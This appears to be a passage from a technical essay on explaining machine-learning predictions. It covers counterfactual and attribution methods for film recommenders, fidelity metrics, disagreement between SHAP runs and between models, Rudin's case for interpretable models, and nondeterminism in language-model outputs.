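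*Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Recommenders* (Tran, Ghazimatin and Saha Roy, 2021) presents ACCENT, a method that looks for a set of films whose removal from the user's records would change the top recommendation. It takes the top recommendation and a possible replacement, and uses FIA to estimate how much removing each film would narrow the gap between their scores. It then adds films to the set, starting with the largest estimate, until the estimated gap closes. If the gap is 0.30 and the largest estimates are 0.18, 0.15 and 0.05, the set contains the first two films. ACCENT repeats this for other possible replacements and returns the smallest set. In one example, removing both *Goodfellas* and *The Godfather* from a user's records would change the recommendation from *The Godfather II* to *Apt Pupil*.

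Such a statement can be false, so Tran and colleagues tested theirs for 452 users by retraining without the named films, taking replacements from each user's top five. For one neural recommender, the predicted replacement came first 57 percent of the time, and explanations named 4.7 films on average. For another, the figures were 82 percent and 2.8 films. One source of error is that ACCENT adds up the effects of removing films one at a time, which is inaccurate when films interact, as A and B do in the small recommender. *On the Relationship Between Counterfactual Explainer and Recommender* (2022) also warns that this kind of search can give shorter explanations with higher error rates.

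### Deleting films from the input

"If you had not watched A" can mean removing the record from the training data, as FIA and ACCENT do, or keeping the trained model as it is and deleting A from the history it receives, as other methods do. The small recommender learned its four numbers from many users, so removing one person's record from training would hardly change anything, but deleting A from that person's history lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2.

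LXR, from Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, in *A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems*, trains a second neural network to find the films that matter in this sense. As Varasteh, Bogina and colleagues (2026), in *Why This, Not That?*, describe it, the network takes a history x and a recommended film, and returns a set of scores m, with a number between 0 and 1 for each film in the history. Leaving out the weights on the three terms, the loss they build on is roughly

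−log f(x ∘ m) + log f(x ∘ (1 − m)) + |m|

where ∘ multiplies two lists entry by entry. The loss is low if the recommended film scores well on the films that m selects and badly on the rest, and if m selects few films. Training changes only the explaining network and leaves the recommender alone. Once trained, LXR can explain a recommendation quickly, but it is also an opaque model, so people need to test its answers.

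Varasteh and colleagues adapt LXR to explain why one film ranks above another, a question that suits ranked lists better. Their simplest version multiplies a watched film's LXR score for the higher item by one minus its score for the lower item. A watched film with scores of 0.6 and 0.1 gets 0.54, while one with 0.8 and 0.9 gets only 0.08, because it supports both items. This version would miss C in the example above. C decides the order by lowering the rival's score, but its product is zero because it does nothing for the new film. Another version trains directly on the gap between the two items' scores, so it can pick up films like C.

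Short explanations often fail these tests, and successful ones can be long. Nguyen and colleagues compared eleven methods on six recommenders. With matrix factorisation on MovieLens 1M, deleting the films that LXR selected pushed the recommended film out of the top three 81 percent of the time, but this took an average of 11 deletions. ACCENT selected about one film and succeeded 18 percent of the time. In Tran and colleagues' own test of ACCENT, an explanation succeeded if another film took first place. Some methods for recommenders that work on the whole network of users and films needed tens of thousands of deletions, too many for anyone to read as an explanation.

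### SPINRec

*Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPINRec, which adapts integrated gradients to recommenders. Integrated gradients divides up the difference between a user's score and a baseline's score, and the obvious baseline is an empty history.

An empty history is a poor baseline because it hides the effect of films the user hasn't watched. Such a film is 0 in both the user's history and the baseline, so it never changes along the path between them and gets no credit. For example, the rival scores 0.9 both for the user who hasn't watched C and for an empty history, which leaves no difference to explain. If the baseline is instead someone who has watched C, for whom the rival scores 0.6, the whole difference of 0.3 comes from not having watched C. An empty history is also unlike that of any established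 user, and the model's slopes near it may be weak or misleading.

SPINRec therefore uses other people's histories as baselines:

1. It draws a number of real users' histories at random. In one experiment, results stopped improving at about ten.
2. It calculates a separate attribution against each of them.
3. It tests each attribution by changing the user's history, and returns the one with the best fidelity score.

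The attributions can differ a great deal, because a film that the user and the baseline user have both watched gets no credit.

Barkan and colleagues judge explanations with versions of the deletion and insertion tests. Earlier versions for recommenders deleted a fixed percentage of each history, which could mean two films for one user and twenty for another. Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues (2025), in *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations*, criticise this as inconsistent, and the newer tests use the same small number of films for everyone. There are four measures:

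- POS is 1 if the recommended film stays in the top K after the deletion, and 0 if it drops out. Lower is better.
- DEL is the film's score after the deletion divided by its original score. Lower is better.
- INS is the film's score when the history contains only the named films, divided by its original score. Higher is better.
- CDCG is 1/log₂(1 + rank), using the film's rank after the deletion. It is 1 if the film stays first, 0.63 if it falls to second and 0.29 if it falls to tenth. Lower is better.

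Suppose that, for the user who has watched all three films, the explanation of the new film's score includes only A. Deleting A lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.2, so DEL is 0.25. A alone gives a score of 0.3, so INS is 0.375. The rival still scores 0.6, so the new film falls to second place and CDCG is 0.63. POS is 0 if K is 1.

The table gives average results for a neural recommender on MovieLens 1M, with explanations of four films and K set to 5. "Film similarity" picks the watched films most similar to the recommended one, without testing how the recommender responds to them.

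| Method | POS | DEL | INS | CDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPINRec | 0.637 | 0.863 | 0.757 | 0.560 |
| FIA | 0.699 | 0.865 | 0.715 | 0.615 |
| Plain integrated gradients | 0.705 | 0.870 | 0.716 | 0.621 |
| LXR | 0.737 | 0.877 | 0.727 | 0.661 |
| Film similarity | 0.762 | 0.897 | 0.696 | 0.674 |

SPINRec does best on all four measures, though its lead on DEL is negligible. But even when the four films it ranks as most important are deleted, the recommended film stays in the top five for 64 percent of users, or 91 percent when the recommender is matrix factorisation. A recommendation may rest on dozens of films that each contribute a little, in which case four films cannot account for it. On Yahoo! Music, the recommended item stays in the top five only 46 percent of the time with either recommender. Users' histories may be shorter there, as they are in Nguyen and colleagues' version of the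 data, which would make four items a larger share of each history.

### Choosing an explanation by its score

SPINRec uses a fidelity score to pick the best of several explanations, and Barkan and colleagues then use fidelity scores to evaluate it. Whether this apparent circularity is a problem depends on the conclusion one wants to draw.

Jordan found that when an engineer keeps the best of many training runs, its lead is mostly luck and disappears on new data. An explanation of one recommendation avoids this problem because it only has to hold for one user and one fixed model. If deleting four films from the user's history lowers the recommendation today, it will do the same tomorrow, so a service may as well search for such films directly.

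The selection makes it harder to compare methods fairly, because LIME could also run ten times with different settings and return whichever explanation scored best. A program could even get the best possible DEL score every time without attributions or any theory of how the recommender works, by trying every set of four films. It would be very slow, since a user with 95 films has about 3.2 million such sets.

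It also leaves the source of SPINRec's advantage unclear. Barkan and colleagues credit the sampled histories, which let unwatched films count, citing SPINRec's better results than plain integrated gradients. But the plain version lacks both the sampled histories and the choice among candidates, so either could explain the difference. INS rose and then levelled off as they sampled more histories, but we would also expect this if SPINRec simply had more candidates to choose from. All four measures only delete or keep films the user has watched, so they cannot show whether credit for an unwatched film is correct.

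A better comparison would include a version of SPINRec that picks one of its sampled histories at random or averages over all of them. SPINRec does well on several measures, which is some reassurance that it isn't just exploiting one of them, but the measures overlap a good deal.

### Persuasion and satisfaction

Research on recommendation explanations has traditionally focused more on whether they persuade or satisfy users than on whether they are accurate. These aims can conflict. Suppose the service adds 0.3 to the score of every film it produced itself. "Because you watched A" will probably attract more viewers than "because we made it", even when the bonus decided the ranking.

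The methods above could easily miss such a bonus, because they divide the credit among the films in a user's history. The bonus is the same for every user, so it cancels out in any comparison between two users. Deleting a user's whole history and checking whether the film stays near the top could reveal it.

Many recommender systems learn to write explanations by imitating users' reviews. Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) argue in *FIRE* that this confuses a user's opinion of an item with the system's reason for recommending it, so the text can be fluent without giving that reason.

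People's preferences between explanations can't show whether an explanation gives the recommender's true reasons. Wang, Li and Chen (2025), in *Can Explanations Improve Recommendations?*, asked 566 people to compare explanations of recommended places on Google Maps. They preferred those from the researchers' own system, RecPIE, 61.5 percent of the time, against 16.6 percent for the next most popular method. There is more reason to expect faithful explanations from RecPIE than from most systems, because its recommender receives the written explanation as an input, and training rewards explanations that improve its predictions. But an explanation can improve a prediction without giving the true reason for it. The text might say that someone enjoys quiet afternoons, while the recommender responds only to the word "museum". The paper offers separate evidence that RecPIE's explanations are faithful.

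An unfaithful explanation can still help someone decide what to watch, and a plot description may help more than an account of the model. But the service shouldn't present an unfaithful explanation as the reason for the recommendation.

### Whether ordinary users can have a meaningful account

*Black box algorithms and the rights of individuals* argues that models like these are too complex to explain meaningfully to an ordinary user. Its example is a song recommender built for KKBOX, a large Asian music streaming service. The designers expanded the information about users and songs to 185 inputs, including some that were not explicit in the original data, such as the number of songs per listening session. They combined the predictions of five algorithms in a weighted average. One resulting model contained more than 1,000 decision trees, each at least 16 levels deep. A user who asks why the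 service recommended song X rather than song Y would have to make sense of many trees that favour X and many that favour Y.

The article is right that no ordinary user could follow this calculation, and few engineers could either. But a user doesn't need to understand the model to understand a true statement about it, such as "Without these three songs in your history, Y would have come first." The service can check that statement by deleting the songs, recalculating the inputs and running all five algorithms again. Having more trees makes the check take longer but doesn't make the statement harder to understand.

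The article argues that explanations are worth giving even if the people affected would not understand them. Most patients don't understand their medical treatment either, but they can sue for malpractice, and the court can appoint experts. The article proposes that companies log the important details of automated decisions and submit their systems for certification. This would help people challenge serious decisions, but hardly anyone would hire an expert to dispute a song recommendation.

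A stronger objection is that a recommendation may have no short, true explanation. The tests on MovieLens suggest that this is common. In that case, the service can tell the user that the recommendation reflects many films, none of which mattered much, and list the films that contributed most without claiming that they determined the result.

European law requires less than this for most recommendations. Article 27 of the EU's Digital Services Act applies to online platforms, such as video-sharing sites, that publish material supplied by their users. Their terms and conditions must set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language, including the most significant criteria for what users see and the reasons for their relative importance. Platforms must also describe any options for changing those parameters and, if there are several, let users switch between them easily.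 A general description can meet these disclosure requirements without explaining why a particular person was shown a particular video.

### When a stranger's record changes the list

Even a faithful explanation describes only the copy of the model that the service happens to be using. Gabbolini and colleagues had shown how much a new seed can change a user's list. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) made an early measurement of the effect of changing a single training record. They deleted one random record, such as a play of a song or a visit to a place, and retrained the recommender with the same seed and all other random choices unchanged, so only the deletion could make a difference.

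Deleting one user's record reordered the recommendation lists of unrelated users but barely changed accuracy. One model's mean reciprocal rank fell from 0.8250 to 0.8241. This measure scores each list 1 if the item the user actually chose next is first, 1/2 if it is second, 1/3 if it is third, and so on, then averages the scores.

Oh and colleagues measured the reordering with rank-biased overlap, which takes the share of items two lists have in common in their top one, top two, top three and so on, and averages those shares. Identical lists score 1. Four recommenders trained on visits to places had average scores between 0.78 and 0.93 after one random deletion.

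These figures may overstate what users would notice. Oh and colleagues recommend a setting that favours the top of the list, under which random lists of thousands of items would score close to zero. But they say that two randomly shuffled lists score about 0.5, which is the score when all depths are weighted equally, so much of the measured reordering may be far down the list. However, they report similar drops in the overlap of top-ten lists, which users would see.

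Oh and colleagues give two reasons for the instability. First, removing a record changes one small update during training, which changes every later update. Second, training rewards the model for ranking the right next item near the top, but not for putting the rest in any particular order. Accuracy stays steady because mean reciprocal rank also ignores the order of the other items.

Some records matter much more than others. Early records tend to have larger effects because more updates follow them. Oh and colleagues linked each record to the next one involving the same user or the same item, then deleted the record that led to the most others through these links. The overlap fell from 0.93 to 0.67 for the recommender that had been the most stable. The top-ten lists changed most for users whose recommendations were already inaccurate.

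In *FINEST* (2024), Oh, Ustun and colleagues later tried to make the lists more stable. They saved the lists from a trained model and then trained it further on slightly altered records, with a penalty for departing from the saved lists. They report much greater stability without a loss of accuracy. But the saved lists came from one training run. Another run might have produced different lists, and the method provides no reason to prefer the saved ones.

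This instability limits how fully a system can explain a recommendation to a user. Suppose the new film scores 0.80 and the rival 0.79, and one other user's record in the training data would have been enough to reverse their order. "Because you watched A and B" may correctly explain why the new film scored well, and deleting A or B from the user's history may push it down the list. But the new film ranked above the rival only by chance, because of which records were in the training data, and no explanation based on the user's own history can show that.

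A service could find out how often this happens by retraining its recommender on several bootstrap samples of the records. If a film stays near the top of a user's list in every version, the user's history probably explains most of its position. If it ranks that high in only a few, the service could present it as one of several equally good suggestions.

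## When explanations of the same prediction disagree

A lender can run the same explanation program twice on one refused application and get two different lists of reasons. This is an example of explanation multiplicity, in which the same prediction has substantively different explanations, each validly produced. The differences can come from random sampling inside an explanation method, from the choice of method, or from the choice among models that predict equally well. More computation reduces sampling differences, and specifying more clearly what the explanation should answer resolves many differences between methods, but neither helps when equally good models base the same prediction on different factors.

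### One method, run twice

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a loan applicant, Alice, whom a neural network rejects with high confidence. One run of SHAP ranks her credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration highest. A second run, on the same network and application, ranks her savings, checking account and credit history highest. The two lists share none of their top three features, so Alice doesn't know what to work on before she applies again.

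SHAP usually fills in absent inputs from a random sample of other people, called the background, and a different sample gives different shares. Suppose the small recommender's background is ten users, of whom six have watched A, four have watched B and two have watched both. For someone who has watched both films, A's share of the score is then 0.20 and B's is 0.26. If instead four have watched A, six have watched B and two have watched both, the shares are 0.32 and 0.16. If the background is all users, who are spread evenly over the four rows of the recommender's table, the shares are 0.25 and 0.20, so the first sample ranks the films in the wrong order.

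Hwang and colleagues measured how often this happens using four datasets (two of loan records, one of incomes and one of diabetes patients) and five kinds of model, from single decision trees to neural networks. They kept each trained model fixed and ran SHAP five times, with a new background of 100 people each time. Separately, they kept the explainer's seed fixed and retrained the model. Retraining generally changed the explanations more than new backgrounds did on the two small datasets, and less on the two large ones.

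They compared pairs of runs using the ordinary distance between their lists of shares, along with measures based only on the rankings, such as how many of the top three factors the runs had in common. To set a threshold for disagreement, they generated artificial rankings by scrambling a common order to various degrees. They counted a pair of runs as disagreeing if the difference between them was larger than the average difference produced by the mildest scrambling.

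The distance measure showed almost no disagreement. For the least stable kind of network, the top-three measure showed disagreement in 24 to 30 percent of pairs on three of the datasets and 49 percent on the fourth, a collection of 45,000 loan records called Give Me Some Credit. Both results can be right, because small changes in the factors' shares can change which three rank highest. Suppose six factors have shares between 0.048 and 0.055, and a second run reverses their order. No share moves by more than 0.007, but the top three are now three different factors.

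Alice's case is extreme. On the dataset it comes from, with the same kind of network, the most common top factor ranked first in about 96 percent of runs. On the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the most common top factor ranked first in only 70 percent of runs, and two runs had different top factors 43 percent of the time.

A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared confident predictions (above 0.9 or below 0.1) with uncertain ones (between 0.4 and 0.6). Explanations of the uncertain predictions generally varied more, but explanations of the confident ones also varied about as much as the scrambled rankings. For several models on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, the confident predictions had the less stable explanations, probably because their factors had small, similar shares, so slight changes reordered them.

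Some engineers make SHAP more stable by replacing the random background with a few typical people, found by a clustering method called K-means. The explanations then vary much less between runs, but they may differ from those based on all the training data. For a decision tree on Give Me Some Credit, 89 percent of the K-means explanations differed in their top three factors from a reference run that used all the training data as background, compared with only 6 percent of the explanations that used random backgrounds. The typical people are a different baseline, so this version of SHAP consistently explains the prediction relative to them rather than to the full training data.

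A larger background is a better remedy, because the shares become more stable as it grows. For tree-based models, a program can often calculate the shares exactly. One of the experiments on Give Me Some Credit took about 24 hours on a single graphics chip for 9,000 applicants, or roughly ten seconds each, so a lender has time to run the program more than once before refusing someone a loan.

### One model, two methods

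Different explanation methods can disagree even when no sampling is involved. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed data scientists about what they regard as disagreement between explanations, used the answers to build measures of it, and studied how often it occurs. Of the interviewees, 84 percent had encountered such disagreement in their daily work. The disagreement leaves them with little concrete evidence about which explanation to trust, if any.

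Many of these disagreements are between correct answers to different questions. For example, if the recommender's formula contains AB² instead of AB, Shapley values and integrated gradients disagree about which film mattered more, because only integrated gradients depend on the formula's output for half-watched films. A service that cares only about histories a user could really have can therefore choose Shapley values.

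*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that explanation methods agree more, with a setting that lets engineers adjust how much. This could work well if the training makes the network rely less on interactions between features, which cause many of the disagreements. But agreement between methods is weak evidence that either is right, since they can share a fault.

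Earlier research tried to eliminate bad explanation methods. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested the heat maps that are supposed to show which pixels influenced an image network's output. Developers had often chosen between such methods by how sensible the maps looked. One test randomised a trained network's weights, and another trained networks on images with random labels, which left them nothing meaningful to learn. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), only two of the tested methods fully passed. Many still produced a sensible-looking map for a handwritten zero when the network could do no better than guess.

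Such a map can look right because the image itself is visible in it. One method multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value, and the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) notes that a bird's outline remains in the resulting maps throughout the randomisation. Adebayo and colleagues compare this to edge detection, which finds outlines without any training. Integrated gradients involve a similar multiplication, so a crisp outline in their maps is not evidence of what the network has learned.

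### Guessing a model's behaviour from its attributions

People often use attributions to predict what a model would do if an input changed. An applicant who sees that a factor counted in their favour may try to get more of it. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this can fail badly. Their main theorem has four conditions:

- The method is complete, meaning that the shares add up to the difference between the model's score and its average score on the baseline.
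- The method is linear. If the model only adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the share it would get if its function were the whole model.
- The class of models is rich enough to combine the behaviour in question, near the case being explained, with simple straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition.
- The baseline includes values outside the immediate neighbourhood of the case.

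SHAP and integrated gradients are both complete and linear.

Suppose a lender's score depends only on how many credit accounts an applicant has. An applicant with no accounts scores 0.3, and one with five scores 0.6. If the applicant with no accounts is the baseline, any complete method must give the accounts a share of 0.3. But the score could rise by 0.06 with each account, in which case a sixth would raise it to 0.66. Or it could climb to 0.8 at three accounts and then fall by 0.1 with each further one, in which case a sixth would lower it to 0.5. The share is 0.3 in both cases, so the applicant can't use it to work out whether a sixth account would help.

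Bilodeau and colleagues describe such inferences as no better than random guessing. Someone who ignores the model and guesses "another account will help" 70 percent of the time is right 70 percent of the time about models for which it helps and 30 percent of the time about models for which it hurts. These two rates add up to 100 percent, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule based only on the attributions can guarantee a higher total across all the models in the class.

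A guarantee has to hold in the worst case, and the models people actually train might be easier to explain. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of eight datasets, five tabular and three of images. They tested whether attributions showed whether to increase or decrease an input to raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that input. SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. Plain gradients and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, probably because both tests were about small changes, but no method did well on images.

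Shapley values can still be a sound way to divide up a score, but the applicant's question is a different one. Running the model once more, with six accounts instead of five, would answer it.

Bilodeau and colleagues also calculate how many runs a harder question needs. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether the output ever changes by at least ε when one input moves by up to δ, and knows that the output never changes more than L times as fast as the input. Trying n random values in that range never raises a false alarm, and it detects a real effect with a probability of at least

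1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

If ε is 0.01, δ is 0.05 and L is 1, five runs are enough for a probability of 92 percent. The number of runs needed grows quickly when several inputs can change together. For ten inputs, such as ten pixels of a watermark, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that a probability of 90 percent takes roughly 20,000 runs. That is a lot for one explanation, but an engineer investigating a suspected shortcut might think it worthwhile.

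### Equally good models with different reasons

The recommender f and its twin g, which uses film C wherever f uses A, both give a score of 0.8 to someone who has watched all three films. With an empty history as the baseline, the Shapley values are:

| Film | Model f | Model g | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| C | 0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

The values for f and g are each exact for their own model. If the service retrains overnight and gets g instead of f, the main reason for this user's recommendation changes from A to C, while the score stays the same. Running SHAP for longer or using a better explanation method would not remove this disagreement.

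*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that if two acceptable models rank a pair of inputs in opposite orders, no ranking can match every model, stay the same whichever model training produces, and decide the order of every pair. For the recommender, a ranking with A above C is wrong for g, one with C above A is wrong for f, and one that changes with the model is not stable. The paper avoids this conflict by allowing ties, so a ranking meant to hold for both models would rank A and C equally.

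Explanations can also differ between neural networks that make the same prediction. Apicella and colleagues trained pools of 100 networks, varying one source of randomness at a time. They compared the most important inputs for pairs of similarly accurate networks that gave the same answer. On three tabular datasets, these inputs generally differed most between networks with different starting weights. These pools also tended to contain fewer near-best networks, so the number of good models is a poor guide to how much their explanations differ. On images, the source of randomness mattered less, though the image networks also had a different design.

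Explanations disagree more between different kinds of model. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, then compared the models' SHAP feature rankings in pairs for each test case on which all five gave the same answer. The rank correlation, where 1 means an identical order, was below 0.5 in 35.4 percent of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

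On census income data, XGBoost, a tree-based model, typically relied most on marital status, relationship and occupation, while logistic regression relied most on education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination might flag one model and pass the other, even though both made the same predictions for the people concerned.

The models in this study agreed only on the yes-or-no answer and could still differ in the scores that SHAP divides up, so their agreement was weaker than that between f and g. For example, the original recommender, f, and the simpler 0.4A + 0.3B make the same recommendation to every user, but they give someone who has watched only A scores of 0.3 and 0.4, respectively. Compared with the average user, the largest share under f is −0.20 for not having watched B, followed by 0.15 for having watched A. Under the simpler model, the largest is 0.20 for having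 watched A, followed by −0.15 for not having watched B. Both models decline to recommend the film, but the largest factor lowers the score under f and raises it under the simpler model. The logistic regressions were also about three percentage points less accurate on average than the tree-based models, so not everyone would call them equally good.

Thackshanaramana also offers a theorem that the gap between tree-based and linear models persists however much data there is. The theorem assumes that the true pattern contains at least one interaction, and that tree-based models converge on that pattern as the data grow. Thackshanaramana says that virtually every real table with correlated inputs satisfies the first assumption, but correlated inputs don't have to interact. For example, two films can always occur together in the records while each adds a fixed amount to the score.

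The proof also has a weakness. It shows that two tree-based models have the same explanation by using only the fact that their outputs agree, and that reasoning would also apply to a tree and a linear model with the same outputs. The gap between explanations must therefore come from different scores behind the same yes-or-no decisions. This supports only the more modest claim that two models can make the same decisions and still have different explanations because they compute different scores.

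In a control experiment, XGBoost models trained with different seeds agreed perfectly, and the paper concludes from this that randomness in training explains none of the gap. But XGBoost's default settings use no random sampling, so the two copies were probably identical. Pairs of neural networks disagreed substantially 34 percent of the time, compared with 10 percent for pairs of tree-based models and 40 to 49 percent for pairs of different kinds of model. Thackshanaramana acknowledges that the theorem does not account for the disagreement between neural networks.

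### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that people should not try to repair opaque models with explanations at all when a decision is serious. They should use inherently interpretable models, whose own structure is simple enough to serve as the explanation. The argument runs roughly as follows:

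1. In a high-stakes decision, people need to be able to check the model's actual reasons.
2. A post hoc explanation may not give those reasons.
3. An inherently interpretable model does give them.
4. An interpretable model can be about as accurate as the black box.
5. So people should use an interpretable model for high-stakes decisions, and not a black box with an explanation attached.

*The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) supports the first premise by pointing out that even one wrong answer may be too many when the stakes are high. It notes that machine learning developed around low-stakes tasks such as online advertising and handwriting recognition. One of its high-stakes examples is from the 2018 California wildfires, when Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. The argument does not apply to the streaming service, because recommending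 a film is not a high-stakes decision.

A good deal of evidence supports the second premise, and so does a simple argument. An explanation that matched the model on every input would have to be as complicated as the model, so a short explanation must leave something out.

But an incomplete explanation can still be correct. The statement "You would have got the loan with an income of £45,000" omits nearly everything about the model, yet the lender can confirm it by running the model once with that income. A partial explanation can fully answer a narrow question, but people may mistake it for the answer to a broader one, such as why the lender refused the loan.

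Babic and Cohen (2023), in *The Algorithmic Explainability “Bait and Switch”*, take the objection further, arguing that post hoc explanations are not unique, not sincere and produced after the fact, so people can't use them to plan, to learn the real reasons for a decision or to decide whether anyone deserves blame. The reply about narrow questions works fairly well for planning, because a tested counterfactual is a fact about the model, whatever else is true of it. The reply works much less well for blame, because a true statement about income doesn't show whether race also counted against an applicant who suspects it did.

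Lawmakers sometimes ask for the broader answer. Babic and Cohen cite Canada's Bill C-27, which would have required organisations to give "the reasons or principal factors that led to the prediction". Alice's lender could have met that requirement by giving her either of the two lists.

Rudin's conclusion applies only where the fourth premise holds. It is a reasonable default for credit scoring, and a lender should have to justify departing from it. Where no interpretable model is nearly as accurate, as may happen with medical scans, a hospital has to choose between more correct diagnoses and reasons that its doctors can check. Babic and Cohen accept that interpretable models are sometimes less accurate, and would rather people faced that choice openly than used an explanation to hide it.

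### Inherently interpretable models

A scorecard removes two of the causes of disagreement, because explaining it requires no random sampling and a person can read it directly, which leaves little reason to run competing explanation methods. But other scorecards may fit the data equally well and lead to different reasons for the same prediction. The recommenders f and g are both one-line formulas that anyone can read, and the reasons for their recommendations to the same user still differ.

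Spieker, Betten and colleagues (2025), in *Rashomon in the Streets*, found this kind of disagreement in models of driving scenes. To link a car's actions to the objects around it, they trained 100 tree-based models and selected 32 similarly accurate neural networks. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement about the full ranking of inputs averaged 0.32 among the tree-based models and 0.07 among the networks. Agreement about the few most important inputs was higher in both groups. The researchers treat the tree-based models as interpretable, but concede that practical versions may be large enough to need explanation methods too. The result is therefore better evidence about large collections of trees than about scorecards.

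Language models are the hardest test for Rudin's proposal, since nobody can write one as a scorecard. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) describes Steerling-8B, a model with eight billion parameters that is interpretable in a more limited sense. Just before the output, the network has to represent its state partly in terms of named concepts, such as "Mediterranean cuisine", from a library of more than 33,000. The score of each candidate word is then the exact sum of the concepts' contributions and a remainder that no concept accounts for. For example, if the cuisine concept adds 1.5 to the score of "olive", other concepts add 0.4 and the remainder is 0.3, the score is 2.2. Switching off the cuisine concept at that point lowers the score to 0.7.

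Steerling-8B also avoids a problem with deletion tests, which can give a model inputs unlike those it was trained on, such as a photograph with a grey square over the dog's head. Steerling-8B was trained to fill in hidden words, so its training inputs already had words missing.

The concept layer seems to reduce performance only slightly. In experiments with models of different sizes, the loss did not grow with scale, and the measures of interpretability improved. Steerling-8B scored within about 10 percent of comparable open models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computation, but it is unclear how much of that gap is due to the concepts and how much to the smaller amount of training computation. Eight billion parameters is also small by current standards, so the method's performance in a leading model remains a projection.

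Madsen and colleagues do not call the whole model transparent. A reader can learn that "sports" raised a word's score, but a large opaque network still computes how strongly the text suggests sports. The label "sports" may also be incomplete, because the concept could carry hidden information about gender. Two training runs could also give the same concepts different weights, but the shared library makes such differences easier to spot than when each model has its own unnamed features.

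### Reporting a range of explanations

A range of explanations can show which parts depend on an arbitrary choice. Across f and g, B's share is always 0.3, while the shares of A and C each range from 0 to 0.4 but always add up to 0.4. The service can therefore say that B contributed 0.3 and that A and C together contributed 0.4, and add that the records don't show how to divide that 0.4 between A and C.

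Averaging the attributions would hide this, because A and C would get 0.2 each and B would come first, although neither model ranks B first. Apicella and colleagues recommend publishing any averaged attribution with a measure of spread, or with the share of models in which each input is among the most important.

Thackshanaramana proposes scoring each case by the average rank correlation between the explanations from several models that agree on the answer. When four models had a score above 0.7, a fifth model agreed with them 89 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent when the score was below 0.5. The cutoffs came from the same datasets as the test, so a lender would have to check them on its own data.

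The range should not mix sampling differences with differences between models. If Alice's top three factors change when the lender reruns SHAP on the same network, the lender should use a larger background sample until they stop changing. If they change when the lender retrains the network, more computation won't remove the variation, which is worth reporting. Even then, the lender can explain her refusal only from the network that produced it. The lender can use the other networks to check whether an equally good one would have refused her for the same reasons.

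Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that how to present a range to people without technical training is an open problem. An applicant may have little use for a spread of values for ten factors. Testing one piece of advice on many retrained copies of the model may be more useful. If paying off a credit line would reverse the refusal in 19 copies out of 20, the lender can recommend it with some confidence. If it works in only eight, the applicant should know that the advice may stop working the next time the lender retrains the model.

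## Language models: varying answers and the reasons given for them

Most of the models discussed so far return the same output for the same input, so there is at least a fixed prediction to explain. A chatbot built on a language model may answer the same question by recommending one phone in the morning and another in the afternoon, even though it hasn't been retrained. It can also give reasons for either choice, which a film recommender can't do, but those reasons may not describe how the model produced its answer.

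### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or part of a word. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a score, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of token i = e^(sᵢ/T) / Σ e^(sⱼ/T)

Here sᵢ is the token's score, the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and T is a setting called the temperature. The software draws a token at random with these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

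Suppose a streaming service asks a language model to choose between a new film and its rival. The first tokens of the two titles score 0.8 and 0.6, and every other token has a negligible probability. At a temperature of 1, the model names the new film with a probability of 0.55, so two identical requests get different answers about half the time. At 0.1, the probability is 0.88. At a temperature of zero, the software always takes the highest-scoring token, so the model should name the new film every time.

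A temperature of zero removes the randomness but also hides near-ties. Scores of 0.800 and 0.799 would produce the same steady answer as scores of 0.8 and 0.1, and the user could not tell that the first pair was nearly tied.

### Different answers at temperature zero

A language model can give different answers to the same prompt even at a temperature of zero. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Horace He, 2025) describes a test in which a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model received the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. It produced 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times.

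All 1,000 answers were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 of them gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York", and eight gave it as "New York City". Both are true, but each token becomes part of the input for the next one, so a single different word can change the rest of the answer.

The differences begin with rounding. Computers store most numbers to a limited precision, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 + 4 rounds back to 1,000, and adding another 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 8, and 1,000 + 8 rounds to 1,010.

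He attributes the varying answers to the way servers batch requests. A server handles several users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects how the program divides up its sums. Other people's requests can therefore change the rounding in one user's calculation, and if two tokens are nearly tied, this can change the answer. A common alternative explanation is that the parallel parts of a graphics chip finish in an unpredictable order. This can happen during training, but He argues that it is not the cause here, because the operations that generate text normally add their numbers in the same order when they process the same batch.

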